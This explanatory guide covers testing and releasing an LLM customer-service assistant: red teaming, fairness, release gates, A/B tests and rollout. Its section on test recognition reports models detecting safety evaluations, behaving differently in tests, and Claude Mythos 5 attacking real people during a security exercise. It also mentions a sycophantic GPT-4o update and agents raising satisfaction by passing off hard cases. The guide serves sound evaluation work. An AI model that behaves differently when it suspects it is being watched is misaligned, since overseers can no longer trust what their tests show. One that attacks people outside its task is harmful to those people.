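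Conversations are also harder to replay than single questions, because the new build may answer the first message differently, so that the red teamer's second message no longer makes sense. Testers can keep the old conversation up to the last customer message and have the new build write only the next reply, which makes the test easier to repeat. They can also have a model play the customer and adapt to the new build's replies, which is closer to a real attack.

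OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale with a model built for long tasks. It reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that after staff began using the model, it failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff use led to better tests, which is a strong argument for a small trial before a wide release.

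### Google's four kinds of safety evaluation

Once developers have studied a failure in detail, the case can no longer give an independent view of their work. Google deals with this by dividing safety evaluation into four kinds:

| Kind | Who does it, and when | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The developers, throughout training | To measure progress towards the launch criteria and the effect of each fix |
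| Assurance | A group outside the development team, usually at major milestones | To inform governance and review |
| Red teaming | Specialists in safety, policy, security and other fields | To find weaknesses through less structured attacks |
| External | Independent experts, who may design their own tests | To find limitations and stress-test the model |

Google strictly controls the assurance data and gives developers only general findings, which keeps them from overfitting the model to the test prompts. However, a general finding such as "the model failed more privacy tests than last time" is much harder to act on than a list of failures. Developers get more detailed results from development tests and red teaming.

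Google wrote this scheme for people who train models, but a small company can copy the principle. The manager of the shop's returns desk could write 100 difficult requests and hide them from the developers. After each test, she would tell the developers how many requests of each type had failed. If they needed to see a conversation to repair a serious fault, she could show it to them and write a replacement.

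### When models recognise a test

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the test data is kept from its developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably pursues the goals people have set for it (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

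AISI's alignment tests present unusual situations, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model would recognise 96% of a shop's test questions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. A question about returning headphones offers far fewer clues that it is a test.

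The figure also doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring that effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read a model's internal states and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. For Opus 5.5, the share was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

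In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the worry that models behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its performance considerably, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that misreads a test may therefore fail it and still behave well with real users. The study covered one kind of safety test at one company, so other tests could make models look safer than they are.

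A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI security exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. If the refund assistant reveals a card number in a test, the shop should take the leak seriously even if the model had guessed that the customer was invented.

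A pass in an obviously artificial test is the more doubtful result, so one remedy is to make tests resemble real use. In OpenAI's "deployment simulation", a new model continues the beginnings of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from the company, reports that models suspected they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases. It works less well for rare dangers, which may not appear in a sample of ordinary conversations, so OpenAI still needs targeted tests for those.

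The shop can apply the same idea with little effort by basing its safety tests on old customer emails, replacing the personal details with realistic ones, and putting the difficult request where a customer might make it. Testers should avoid customers called "Test User" and order numbers like 12345. They can also run a few requests in both an artificial and a realistic form. If the assistant declines to reveal an address in the artificial form but reveals it in the realistic one, the artificial test made the product look safer than it is.

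## How is unfair treatment of different groups tested?

Unfair treatment rarely shows in a single conversation. If the refund assistant gives the wrong deadline to a customer who writes in Singaporean English, it may be making the same mistake with everyone, so testers have to compare how it treats different groups.

### Decisions, service and stereotypes

A hiring tool can make biased decisions about people. A chatbot that makes no such decisions can still serve some people worse, for example by misunderstanding their dialect. A program that writes children's stories can spread a stereotype by repeatedly making the nurses women and the surgeons men.

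Stereotypes and biased decisions need different tests. IMDA counts stereotypes as undesirable content, so testers look for them alongside other harmful content. It deals with biased decisions separately and recommends no ready-made benchmark for them, because each product needs its own definition of fairness.

| Product | Main risk | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or loan tool | Biased decisions | Compare outcomes across groups, and change one attribute at a time |
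| Refund assistant or tutor | Worse service | Compare accuracy across groups, and reword questions in other dialects |
| Story or advert writer | Stereotypes | Count how many outputs portray each group in a given role |
| Summariser of care records | Slanted wording that affects later decisions | Change the person's gender and compare the summaries |

### Parity testing

In parity testing, testers run realistic cases from each group and compare the outcomes. Suppose the refund assistant tells 60% of customers in group A that they can return their item, but only 45% in group B (the figures here and in the next two examples are invented). The gap is 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.80 may indicate bias and calls for a closer look.

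The gap could be due to chance. With 100 customers in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, and with 40 in each group, the interval includes zero.

Even a real gap doesn't prove that the assistant is unfair, because the groups may ask about different things. Suppose 75% of customers asking about ordinary goods are still within the deadline, but 25% of those asking about electronics are. If 70% of group A's questions and 40% of group B's concern ordinary goods, and the rest concern electronics, an assistant that makes no mistakes will say yes to 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The shop's policy makes the type of item a legitimate reason for a different answer.

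Equal rates, on the other hand, can hide unequal errors. Here the assistant says yes to 50 of the 100 customers in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies, assistant says yes | 48 | 40 |
| Qualifies, assistant says no | 2 | 10 |
| Doesn't qualify, assistant says yes | 2 | 10 |
| Doesn't qualify, assistant says no | 48 | 40 |

If a product answers 96% of group A's cases correctly and 80% of group B's, group B gets wrong answers five times as often. The four-fifths rule would not flag this gap even if testers applied it to accuracy, because 80% ÷ 96% is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Testers need a correct reference answer for every case to find these errors. IMDA also advises including enough cases with each correct answer in every group.

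### Why measures of fairness conflict

A team might want the assistant to say yes equally often to both groups, to make errors at the same rates, and to be equally reliable when it says yes. It usually can't have all of these. Suppose 60 of 100 customers in group A qualify for a return but only 30 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the assistant says yes to 90% of those who qualify and 10% of those who don't:

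| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | 54 | 27 |
| Wrong yes | 4 | 7 |
| All yes answers | 58 | 34 |
| Share of yes answers that are correct | 93% | 79% |

The error rates are identical for both groups, but the ratio of yes answers is 0.59, and a yes is less reliable in group B. IMDA calls this conflict the impossibility theorem of machine fairness. Better accuracy removes only part of the conflict, because an assistant that made no mistakes would be equally reliable for both groups but would still answer yes twice as often for group A.

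The choice of measure therefore depends on which mistakes matter most. For a hiring tool meant mainly to find qualified candidates, IMDA's suggestion depends on whether a person reviews the tool's recommendations. If someone does, IMDA suggests comparing how many of the qualified candidates in each group the tool finds. If nobody does, IMDA suggests comparing how often its recommendations are right for each group. At the shop, the policy determines the correct answer, so equal error rates are the natural aim, and forcing each group to get the same share of yes answers would mean misstating the policy to some customers.

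Every measure that uses reference answers is valid only if those answers are fair. If the reference answers for a hiring tool come from managers who favoured men, a tool that favours men in the same way will score well.

### Perturbation testing

The shop's old emails seldom state a customer's age or ethnicity, which makes parity testing difficult. Perturbation testing avoids this problem. Testers take one case, change only a name, a dialect or a stated attribute, and compare the two outputs. They don't need reference answers, but they do need to know that the change shouldn't affect the output. IMDA also recommends changing indirect clues, such as a career break to care for children, and combinations of attributes.

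Suppose the shop runs 400 pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name. The outcome is worse for group B in 12 pairs, worse for group A in four, and the same in the other 384. Only the 16 pairs with different outcomes show which group fares worse. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time (an exact two-sided p-value of 0.08). The result is suggestive, and the shop should run more pairs. If 800 pairs gave a split of 24 to 8, the p-value would be about 0.007. The shop should choose the new number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks significant makes false alarms more likely.

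IMDA also suggests reporting the share of outcomes that change, here 4%. That figure is hard to interpret alone because the assistant's answers vary even when the question is the same. Testers should also run some questions twice unchanged. If 4% of those outcomes differ too, the names may have had no effect.

Published name-swap tests disagree about which groups models treat worse. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models gave worse advice to women and another in which they favoured White female-sounding names for jobs and salaries. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026) reports on 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Without that correction,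 36 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 84% of the time.

Their study also shows that a test's design can easily distort its result. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first helped about as much as any demographic difference. In one extra test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, largely because the two groups had received different applications. The gap almost vanished when the researchers compared similar applications. They also added artificial disparities to check their method, which reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest. The shop could check its own test by deliberately making a few of group B's answers worse.

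### What tests of realistic products have found

The closest published case to the refund assistant is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They started with Amazon's published example questions and used software based on linguists' records to rewrite them in five other dialects. They then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors. They typed the resulting 720 prompts into Amazon's app and graded the answers.

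Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the original prompts. Much of the problem came from questions that left out "is". When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the question left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), 69% of the time (25 of 36 prompts) Rufus searched for other products instead of answering.

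These prompts were variations on a small number of questions, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is very large. The software also changed many of the Chicano English prompts little or not at all, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect is uninformative. Harvey and colleagues caution that tests using software-written dialect show how Rufus responds to that text, not how it treats real speakers. The finding is still useful to a developer because it identifies a fixable fault.

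Realistic detail can also change the result of a hiring test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

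This doesn't necessarily contradict Vohra and Ravikiran, who used newer models and minimal prompts. Either difference could explain their result, so a team should test the complete prompt its product will use.

### Do general bias benchmarks predict unfairness in a product?

Ready-made bias benchmarks are much cheaper than any of this. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people from different groups. WinoBias tests whether it links "he" and "she" to stereotypically male and female jobs. Researchers disagree about whether such scores predict how a product will behave.

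*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that prompting doesn't remove a model's stereotypes. The researchers measured stereotypes in four open models' word predictions, then in the models' answers to prompted questions. The results correlated closely for gender (at least 0.94) and age (0.98), but less so for nationality (0.42). Both measurements used the same benchmark material, so the study can't show that a score predicts behaviour in a different task, such as answering refund questions.

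*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short benchmark-style tests with three realistic uses: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for English learners. Of the three Llama 2 models, the medium-sized one looked least biased on all three short tests, but it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons on realistic tasks. Picking a model at random would have matched three times on average. Nine comparisons are few and the models are old, but later work suggests the same pattern.

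Guey, Bougault and colleagues ran ten bias tests on ten leading models for *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026). Eight tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the most biased models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The BBQ test barely distinguished between the models because almost all of them now give neutral answers to it. The direction of bias also depended on the task. Models favoured women when choosing a candidate, but produced male stereotypes when describing people freely.

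The study covered too few models and tests to rule out weak agreement, and Guey and colleagues compared the tests with one another rather than with a finished product. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined decisions more directly, using Chilean surnames. Most of the eight models strongly associated certain surnames with high status, but the strength of this association did not reliably predict favouritism in selection decisions (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.63). That estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only eight models.

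On balance, a poor benchmark score is a reason to investigate, especially for a product that writes about people, but a good score doesn't show that the product is fair. The shop shouldn't use these scores to choose between two suppliers' models. A model that is fair in one realistic use may not be fair in another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in nine areas of application and found that reasoning models did better in medical decision support but worse in education.

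### Finding the component responsible

When tests of the whole product show a gap between groups, IMDA suggests running the same cases on the model alone, then on the model with its system prompt. If the prompt creates or removes the gap, developers can change the prompt without replacing the model. Developers should also check that any filter meant to remove names or gender does so. For the refund assistant, the search step is an obvious possible cause. If it finds the right page for 92% of questions in standard English but only 75% in another dialect (invented figures), instructing the model to be fair won't fix the search results.

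Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's race from their college and favour candidates on that basis. Testers also cannot rely on the model's explanations. In 63 cases where changing the demographic details reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### What the specification has to settle

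The team can't test every possible group, so the specification should name those most likely to use the product and to receive different treatment. The refund assistant sees only text, so the obvious groups to name are those it could distinguish by dialect, spelling, names or anything customers say about themselves. The specification should also set the largest acceptable gap in accuracy between groups. If that is three percentage points and accuracy is about 95%, the shop needs roughly 400 independent cases per group just to estimate the gap to within three points either way.

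Testers also have to specify which differences are legitimate. The assistant's answer should depend on the purchase date but not on the customer's name. If a customer mentions that she is blind and can't read the returns label, the assistant should respond differently, and a test that required identical replies would penalise it for helping her.

Fairness tests need a separate rule for handovers, where the assistant passes a user to staff. An assistant that hands over most dialect speakers may give them few wrong answers, but they will wait longer than everyone else. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately too, because counting them as fair rewards a model for not answering. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 declined every gender-based hiring choice.

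### How a biased scorer hides a biased product

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant correctly answers 95% of questions in standard English but only 85% in another dialect. A model judge passes every correct answer and catches 90% of the wrong answers in standard English. It catches only 30% of the wrong answers in the dialect because it misreads those questions the same way the assistant does. The judge will then pass 95.5% of answers in each group, and the results won't show the ten-point gap. The shop can avoid this by having an expert label answers from each group and calculating the judge's error rates for each group separately.

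Testers can also check a scoring tool by giving it two texts that differ only in the attribute they are studying. Rickman (2025) did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* before comparing summaries of 617 real care records, each in a male and a female version. One of three tools for rating how positive a text sounds gave the original records significantly different scores when only the gender changed, so Rickman dropped it. The other two tools and word counts showed no gender differences in Llama 3's summaries, but they showed that Gemma's summaries described men's health problems more directly and tended to play down women's needs.

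## How do test results become a decision to release?

The shop now has separate results for accuracy, hallucination, safety and fairness, and must use them together to decide whether to release the build. The rule for making this decision is called the release gate. Software can apply part of the rule by comparing scores with thresholds, but a person usually makes the final decision.

### Why not average the scores?

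The simplest gate combines all the scores into a weighted average and releases any build that scores high enough. In this invented example, accuracy counts for 50%, tone for 30% and privacy for 20%:

| | Accurate | Polite | Repeats no card number | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build A** | 96% | 90% | 100% | 95.0% |
| **Build B** | 96% | 99% | 97% | 97.1% |

Build B has the higher average, even though it repeated a card number in 3% of the privacy tests, because its better politeness scores outweighed the leaks. Giving privacy more weight would reverse this result, but a build that leaked slightly less often could still have the higher average.

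With separate thresholds, a build has to meet every threshold to pass. The shop's specification allows no leaked card numbers, so build B fails however polite its replies are. An average is still useful for choosing between builds that pass.

Some measures can block a release, while others only need monitoring. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes three kinds of measure for Dash, Dropbox's workplace search assistant. Failing a yes-or-no check, such as whether an answer cites its sources, stops a change. Missing a numerical limit, such as 95% of responses arriving within five seconds, blocks deployment. Staff track scores for tone and formatting over time on a dashboard.

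Dropbox also applies its gates at several points. Every proposed code change triggers a test of about 150 carefully chosen questions, with results in under ten minutes. Larger and more varied tests follow in a staging environment, a private copy of the product. Developers therefore learn about most faults while they still remember what they changed.

### The cost of requiring every check to pass

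Separate thresholds make it harder for a good build to pass. If five independent checks each wrongly fail a good build 5% of the time, the build passes all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten such checks, it passes 60% of the time. Checks that tend to fail together block fewer good builds, but they also add less protection.

A team can reduce these false alarms by using more test cases, removing checks that duplicate each other, or rerunning a failed check once on new cases. With a rerun, a good build would fail a given check only 0.25% of the time and would pass all five about 99% of the time. But bad builds would also get a second chance, so a check that normally catches a particular fault 80% of the time would catch it only 64% of the time. The shop might accept the lower detection rate for response times, but not for leaked card numbers.

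Another option is a middle outcome between release and rejection, so that a person looks at the near misses.

### Maiorano's study

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a gate of this kind through four weeks of development. The product was an assistant for marketing analytics, built from eight specialised agents and not yet open to outside users. Whenever developers merged code into the main version, software ran a bank of test questions and calculated five measures:

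| Measure | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed with no detected problem | At least 80% |
| Research context preservation | Follow-up research questions where the assistant kept track of the conversation | At least 90% |
| P95 latency | The time within which 95% of responses arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety pass rate | Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
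| Evidence coverage | Answers needing retrieval that cite a source | At least 80% |

The gate promoted a build that met all five thresholds. It rejected a build immediately ("rollback") if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold. For evidence coverage, that cutoff was 56%. It held all other builds for engineers to examine.

The study covers 38 runs and about 20 internal releases. The main question bank grew from 59 to 133 tests, and a few runs used smaller sets. The gate promoted 36 runs, rolled back two and held none. Both of the runs it rolled back scored 100% for task success and context and 97% for safety, but 50% for evidence coverage.

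These two runs show the weakness of averages. Their four percentage scores average 86.75% and the corresponding thresholds average 86.25%, so a gate that compared the two averages would have promoted both runs.

Maiorano also ran an ablation, removing parts of the gate to see what changed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 runs, including two that the study calls severe failures. Removing the safety measure changed nothing. Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the main way to tell severe regressions from acceptable builds.

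The ablation can't support that conclusion because it is circular. The two runs counted as severe failures because their evidence coverage was low, so a gate without that measure was bound to miss them. Nobody independently checked whether those builds would have harmed users.

Both rejections came in the first two runs. The gate then promoted 36 runs in a row, so it never stopped a build that had got worse during the study. Perhaps no build got seriously worse, but the thresholds were also loose. The average run failed about 2% of its tasks, and a build could fail nearly ten times as many and still pass.

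The study doesn't report how many test questions needed retrieval. Evidence coverage of 50% could mean 10 answers out of 20 or 1 out of 2, and the later scores of 86% and 90% could come from as few as 7 and 10 questions. The measure also requires only that an answer include a citation, so an answer that cites an irrelevant page can pass.

### An error in the printed gate

The simplified code for the gate in the study's appendix treats higher latency as better. It rejects a build if any measure is below 70% of its target, and otherwise holds the build if any measure is below its target. This works for safety, but for latency it would reject a build that responds in under 10.5 seconds, hold one that takes 12 and accept one that takes 20.

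All 38 runs had a latency under 15 seconds, so the printed code would have promoted none of them, rejecting ten and holding 28. The study's decisions follow the written rule, so the software it used was presumably correct. But anyone who copied the printed code would have a gate that favours slow builds.

A team can catch such mistakes by testing the gate on made-up results. The shop could enter one set of scores that should pass, then change one score at a time to a clear failure and confirm that the decision changes.

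### Did people agree with the gate?

Maiorano checked the automated verdicts on 60 test answers, 40 passes and 20 fails. Two people and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers without seeing those verdicts.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.13 |
| Person 1 and gate | 66.7% | 0.17 |
| Person 2 and gate | 63.3% | 0.00 |
| Person 1 and person 2 | 83.3% | 0.36 |
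| Model judge and person 1 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| Model judge and person 2 | 73.3% | 0.15 |

A kappa of 0.13 means that the judge and the gate agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the gate failed answers for faults that graders who see only the text can't detect. Of the 20 answers it failed, 16 had taken too long and four had gone through the wrong agent or had a measurement problem. The judge accepted 13 of the 20.

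The other disagreements are more worrying. The judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, because they were cut short, invented product features, avoided the question or used the wrong language. The agreement figures imply that the two human graders rejected six and four of the 40. The judge may have been too strict, but all three graders rejected some answers that the gate had passed.

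Maiorano interprets the results as evidence that structural checks and judgements of content complement each other. That seems right, but it also means the gate was incomplete, because an assistant could meet all five thresholds while some of its answers contained invented features.

### A gate that combines both methods

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a broader system that uses both an average and a hard gate. The average combines measures such as task success, groundedness, cost and speed, weighted by the team's priorities. Policy compliance counts for 15% to 25% of the average, but it also has a separate limit that a high average can't override.

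The system was tested with deliberately damaged prompts for sorting support tickets, using about 60 tickets from each of two datasets. One prompt lacked key safety rules, and its policy compliance fell from over 90% to zero on both datasets, a drop large enough that almost any gate would have caught it.

On customer-support tickets, the other prompt raised correct routing from 28% to 35% and overall task success from 27% to 30%, but lowered policy compliance from 97% to 88%. With the published weights, and if nothing else changed, the average would have fallen by only about 0.6 to 1.9 points out of 100, depending on the team's priorities. A team watching the average could easily have missed the drop in compliance, but the gate rejected the prompt.

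The gate rejected the damaged prompts in all four tests. However, the paper reports no comparable test with harmless changes, so a gate that rejected everything would have the same record. One rejection involved very small differences. On the IT tickets, the second prompt's policy compliance fell from 93.3% to 91.5%, apparently because five tickets failed instead of four. Comparing each build with the last one also set a low standard, because the language model routed only about 40% of IT tickets correctly, while a simple word-frequency classifier routed 88%.

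### Human sign-off

An automated release gate can only check what someone decided to measure. The coffee company's gate, for example, caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed. Someone therefore needs to read outputs before release. At Dropbox, engineers manually review 5–10% of the regression tests for each release and trace the cause of any disagreement with the automatic scores.

The manager of the shop's returns desk could approve releases, since her staff will deal with the consequences. She should see the scores for each group of customers, every serious failure, a random sample of answers that passed, and a list of what nobody tested. It helps if she didn't write the prompt or promise the launch date.

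The person who decides on the release should be free to refuse a build that passed every check, but releasing one that failed a check needs stricter rules. For example, she might reasonably accept a six-second response time for a month, with a written reason and a date for fixing it, but she shouldn't be able to waive the rule on card numbers.

Release approval covers one build and lapses if a developer later changes the prompt, so the record should identify the versions of the prompt, model, documents and filters, along with any exceptions.

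Sign-off can become a formality, especially after 36 promotions in a row. To check for this, the team can occasionally submit a build with a known fault, blocked from reaching customers, and see whether the reviewer notices.

### Trials with staff and volunteers

Even careful reviewers see only the conversations that testers thought to create. The next step is usually dogfooding, in which staff use the product in their own work. They leave conversations open over lunch, change their minds and use several features together, so they may find faults that the stored test questions would not trigger.

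Internal use can also miss such faults. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program delete it on every later turn too, so the assistant lost the reasons for its earlier decisions. The change passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of them run only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after releasing the change, and now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

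An opt-in trial brings in people who don't know how the product works. The shop could invite 200 regular customers and tell them the assistant is new. The shop might discover that some people count the 14 days from delivery and others from purchase. The answer "you have 14 days" would pass the stored test, but some customers would still miss the deadline.

Trials can also reveal what people prefer. Earlier in March, Anthropic had reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default. Internal tests showed slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. This looked like a good trade, but the tests couldn't show which effect mattered more to users. Users preferred the more intelligent results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

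Volunteers are probably more patient than other customers and may ask different questions. A trial without a comparison group also can't show whether the new build is better than the old one.

### A/B tests

An A/B test provides that comparison. The company randomly gives some customers the old build and others the new one, then compares what happens. The shop might measure how many customers contact staff again within a week. Stored questions can't be used to measure this because nobody acts on the answers.

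Detecting a small improvement requires many customers. If the new build reduced repeat contacts from 20% to 17%, the shop would need about 2,600 customers in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 1,000 customers a day (an invented figure) split equally between the groups, reaching that number would take just over five days.

The bank Nubank uses A/B tests as the last stage for its customer-support agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that first had to match or beat the existing version in offline tests. For questions about card delivery, the new agent raised a customer-satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of cases resolved without staff by 29 percentage points, compared with earlier agents. Satisfaction rose in all five areas, but in one area the share resolved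 without staff fell slightly because some requests to the model temporarily failed, a problem that a test of answer quality could easily miss.

The company needs to choose carefully which outcome to measure. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult cases to people. Customers may also like an answer that is bad for them, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. An A/B test is a poor way to look for dangerous failures because real people would suffer them, so the shop should test for leaked card numbers before any customer takes part.

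### Do offline scores predict online results?

A/B tests take time, so teams would like to know when they can skip them. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between offline scores and online results. But Nubank sends customers only the versions that passed the offline tests, so its results provide little evidence about how the rejected versions would have done.

Schultzberg (2026) explains in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that such evidence would need to show whether a rise in a model judge's score leads to better results for users, even if the judge is known to agree with experts. A team can learn this only from similar past changes for which it has both offline and online results. Random error in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the offline effect explains 60% of the variation in the true online effect,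 but the raw data would suggest 24%.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, turns this into a rule with three outcomes: release the change, drop it or run an A/B test. The rule limits the risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users. For a hypothetical support agent with that 60% relationship and a risk limit of 10%, it works like this:

| Change in offline score | Decision | Share of changes |
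|---|---|---|
| Rises by at least 2.94 points | Release | 14% |
| Between the two limits | A/B test | 80% |
| Falls by at least 3.02 points | Drop | 6% |

Even with a fairly strong relationship, four changes in five would still need an A/B test.

A biased judge can make a better build score lower in offline tests. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the new build is two percentage points better, but the judge recognises only 87% of its good answers, compared with 90% of the old build's, so the measured score falls by 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make the score more precise but would not correct this bias.

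Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 past A/B tests of news headlines. A model judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online result was the number of clicks. After correction for random error, the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, so under the rule every headline went to an A/B test. This shows that a precise score can be useless for predicting a different outcome. It doesn't show that offline tests generally fail, because clear headlines needn't attract more clicks.

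Researchers at Meta got better results with a chat assistant. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They then combined its score with three other pieces of information, including whether the new model belonged to a more or less capable tier than the current one. They fixed the formula in advance and compared its predictions with 113 later results from eight A/B tests:

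| | Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Models from different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models from the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

The classifier alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times, and the combined formula never did. But almost all the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. Comparisons within a tier more closely match a developer editing a prompt, and for those the measured gain was 3.7 points, but the true gain could be zero. The A/B tests confirmed 25 of the formula's 42 definite predictions within a tier.

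Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to choose which versions to test, but they rely on A/B tests to decide what to launch. Their outcome measures only how much people use the assistant. A customer may return to a refund assistant after an hour because the first answer was wrong.

A model judge's accuracy can also be misleadingly high because the collection of tests is biased. Companies tend to publish A/B tests that the new version won. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a judge that always preferred the changed web page would be right about 75–85% of the time on such collections.

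For the shop, offline tests are good enough to reject a build that gives wrong deadlines or leaks data, because those faults are bad however customers respond. They are much weaker evidence that a new prompt will reduce the returns desk's workload. The shop also has no long record of past changes to show how offline scores relate to real outcomes. A larger company that starts releasing changes on offline scores alone should still send a random sample of them to A/B tests. Otherwise, as Schultzberg points out, it will stop collecting the data that could show that this relationship has weakened.

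### Gradual rollout and a way back

In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new build to a small share of users, often called a canary group, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed.

Suppose a fault affects 1% of the shop's questions, and the shop receives 1,000 questions a day. If 5% of customers have the new build, it will receive about 50 questions a day. The fault has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day and a 97% chance of appearing within a week. It would affect three or four customers that week, compared with about 70 if everyone had the build. The shop should therefore wait before giving the build to more customers. Anthropic calls this wait a soak period.

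A company also has to notice faults after release. Dropbox continuously scores a sample of real conversations using the same measures as its offline tests, and compares results over one, six and 24 hours. A drop below a threshold triggers an alert, and the company can return to the previous version. Commey likewise suggests running the same checks before and after release, because a gap between the results is a reason to investigate.

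The shop should decide in advance what will make it return to the previous version, such as a single leaked card number or a 20% rise in complaints. It also needs to practise the switch, because the old prompt may not work with the new model, and the supplier may have retired the old model. Restoring last month's policy documents along with the prompt could bring back an outdated deadline. Going back also can't undo a promise that a customer has already acted on, so the shop needs stored conversations to find the people affected.

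### Serving faults that Anthropic missed

A fault can also appear when nobody has changed the model or the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic on 29 August made it much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%.
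- **Corrupted output.** A configuration error on 25 August sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- **Faulty word selection.** New code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware. The system sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups, but these didn't catch the faults in time. The company says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still pass. It adds that the symptoms differed between platforms, which made complaints look like random variation, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

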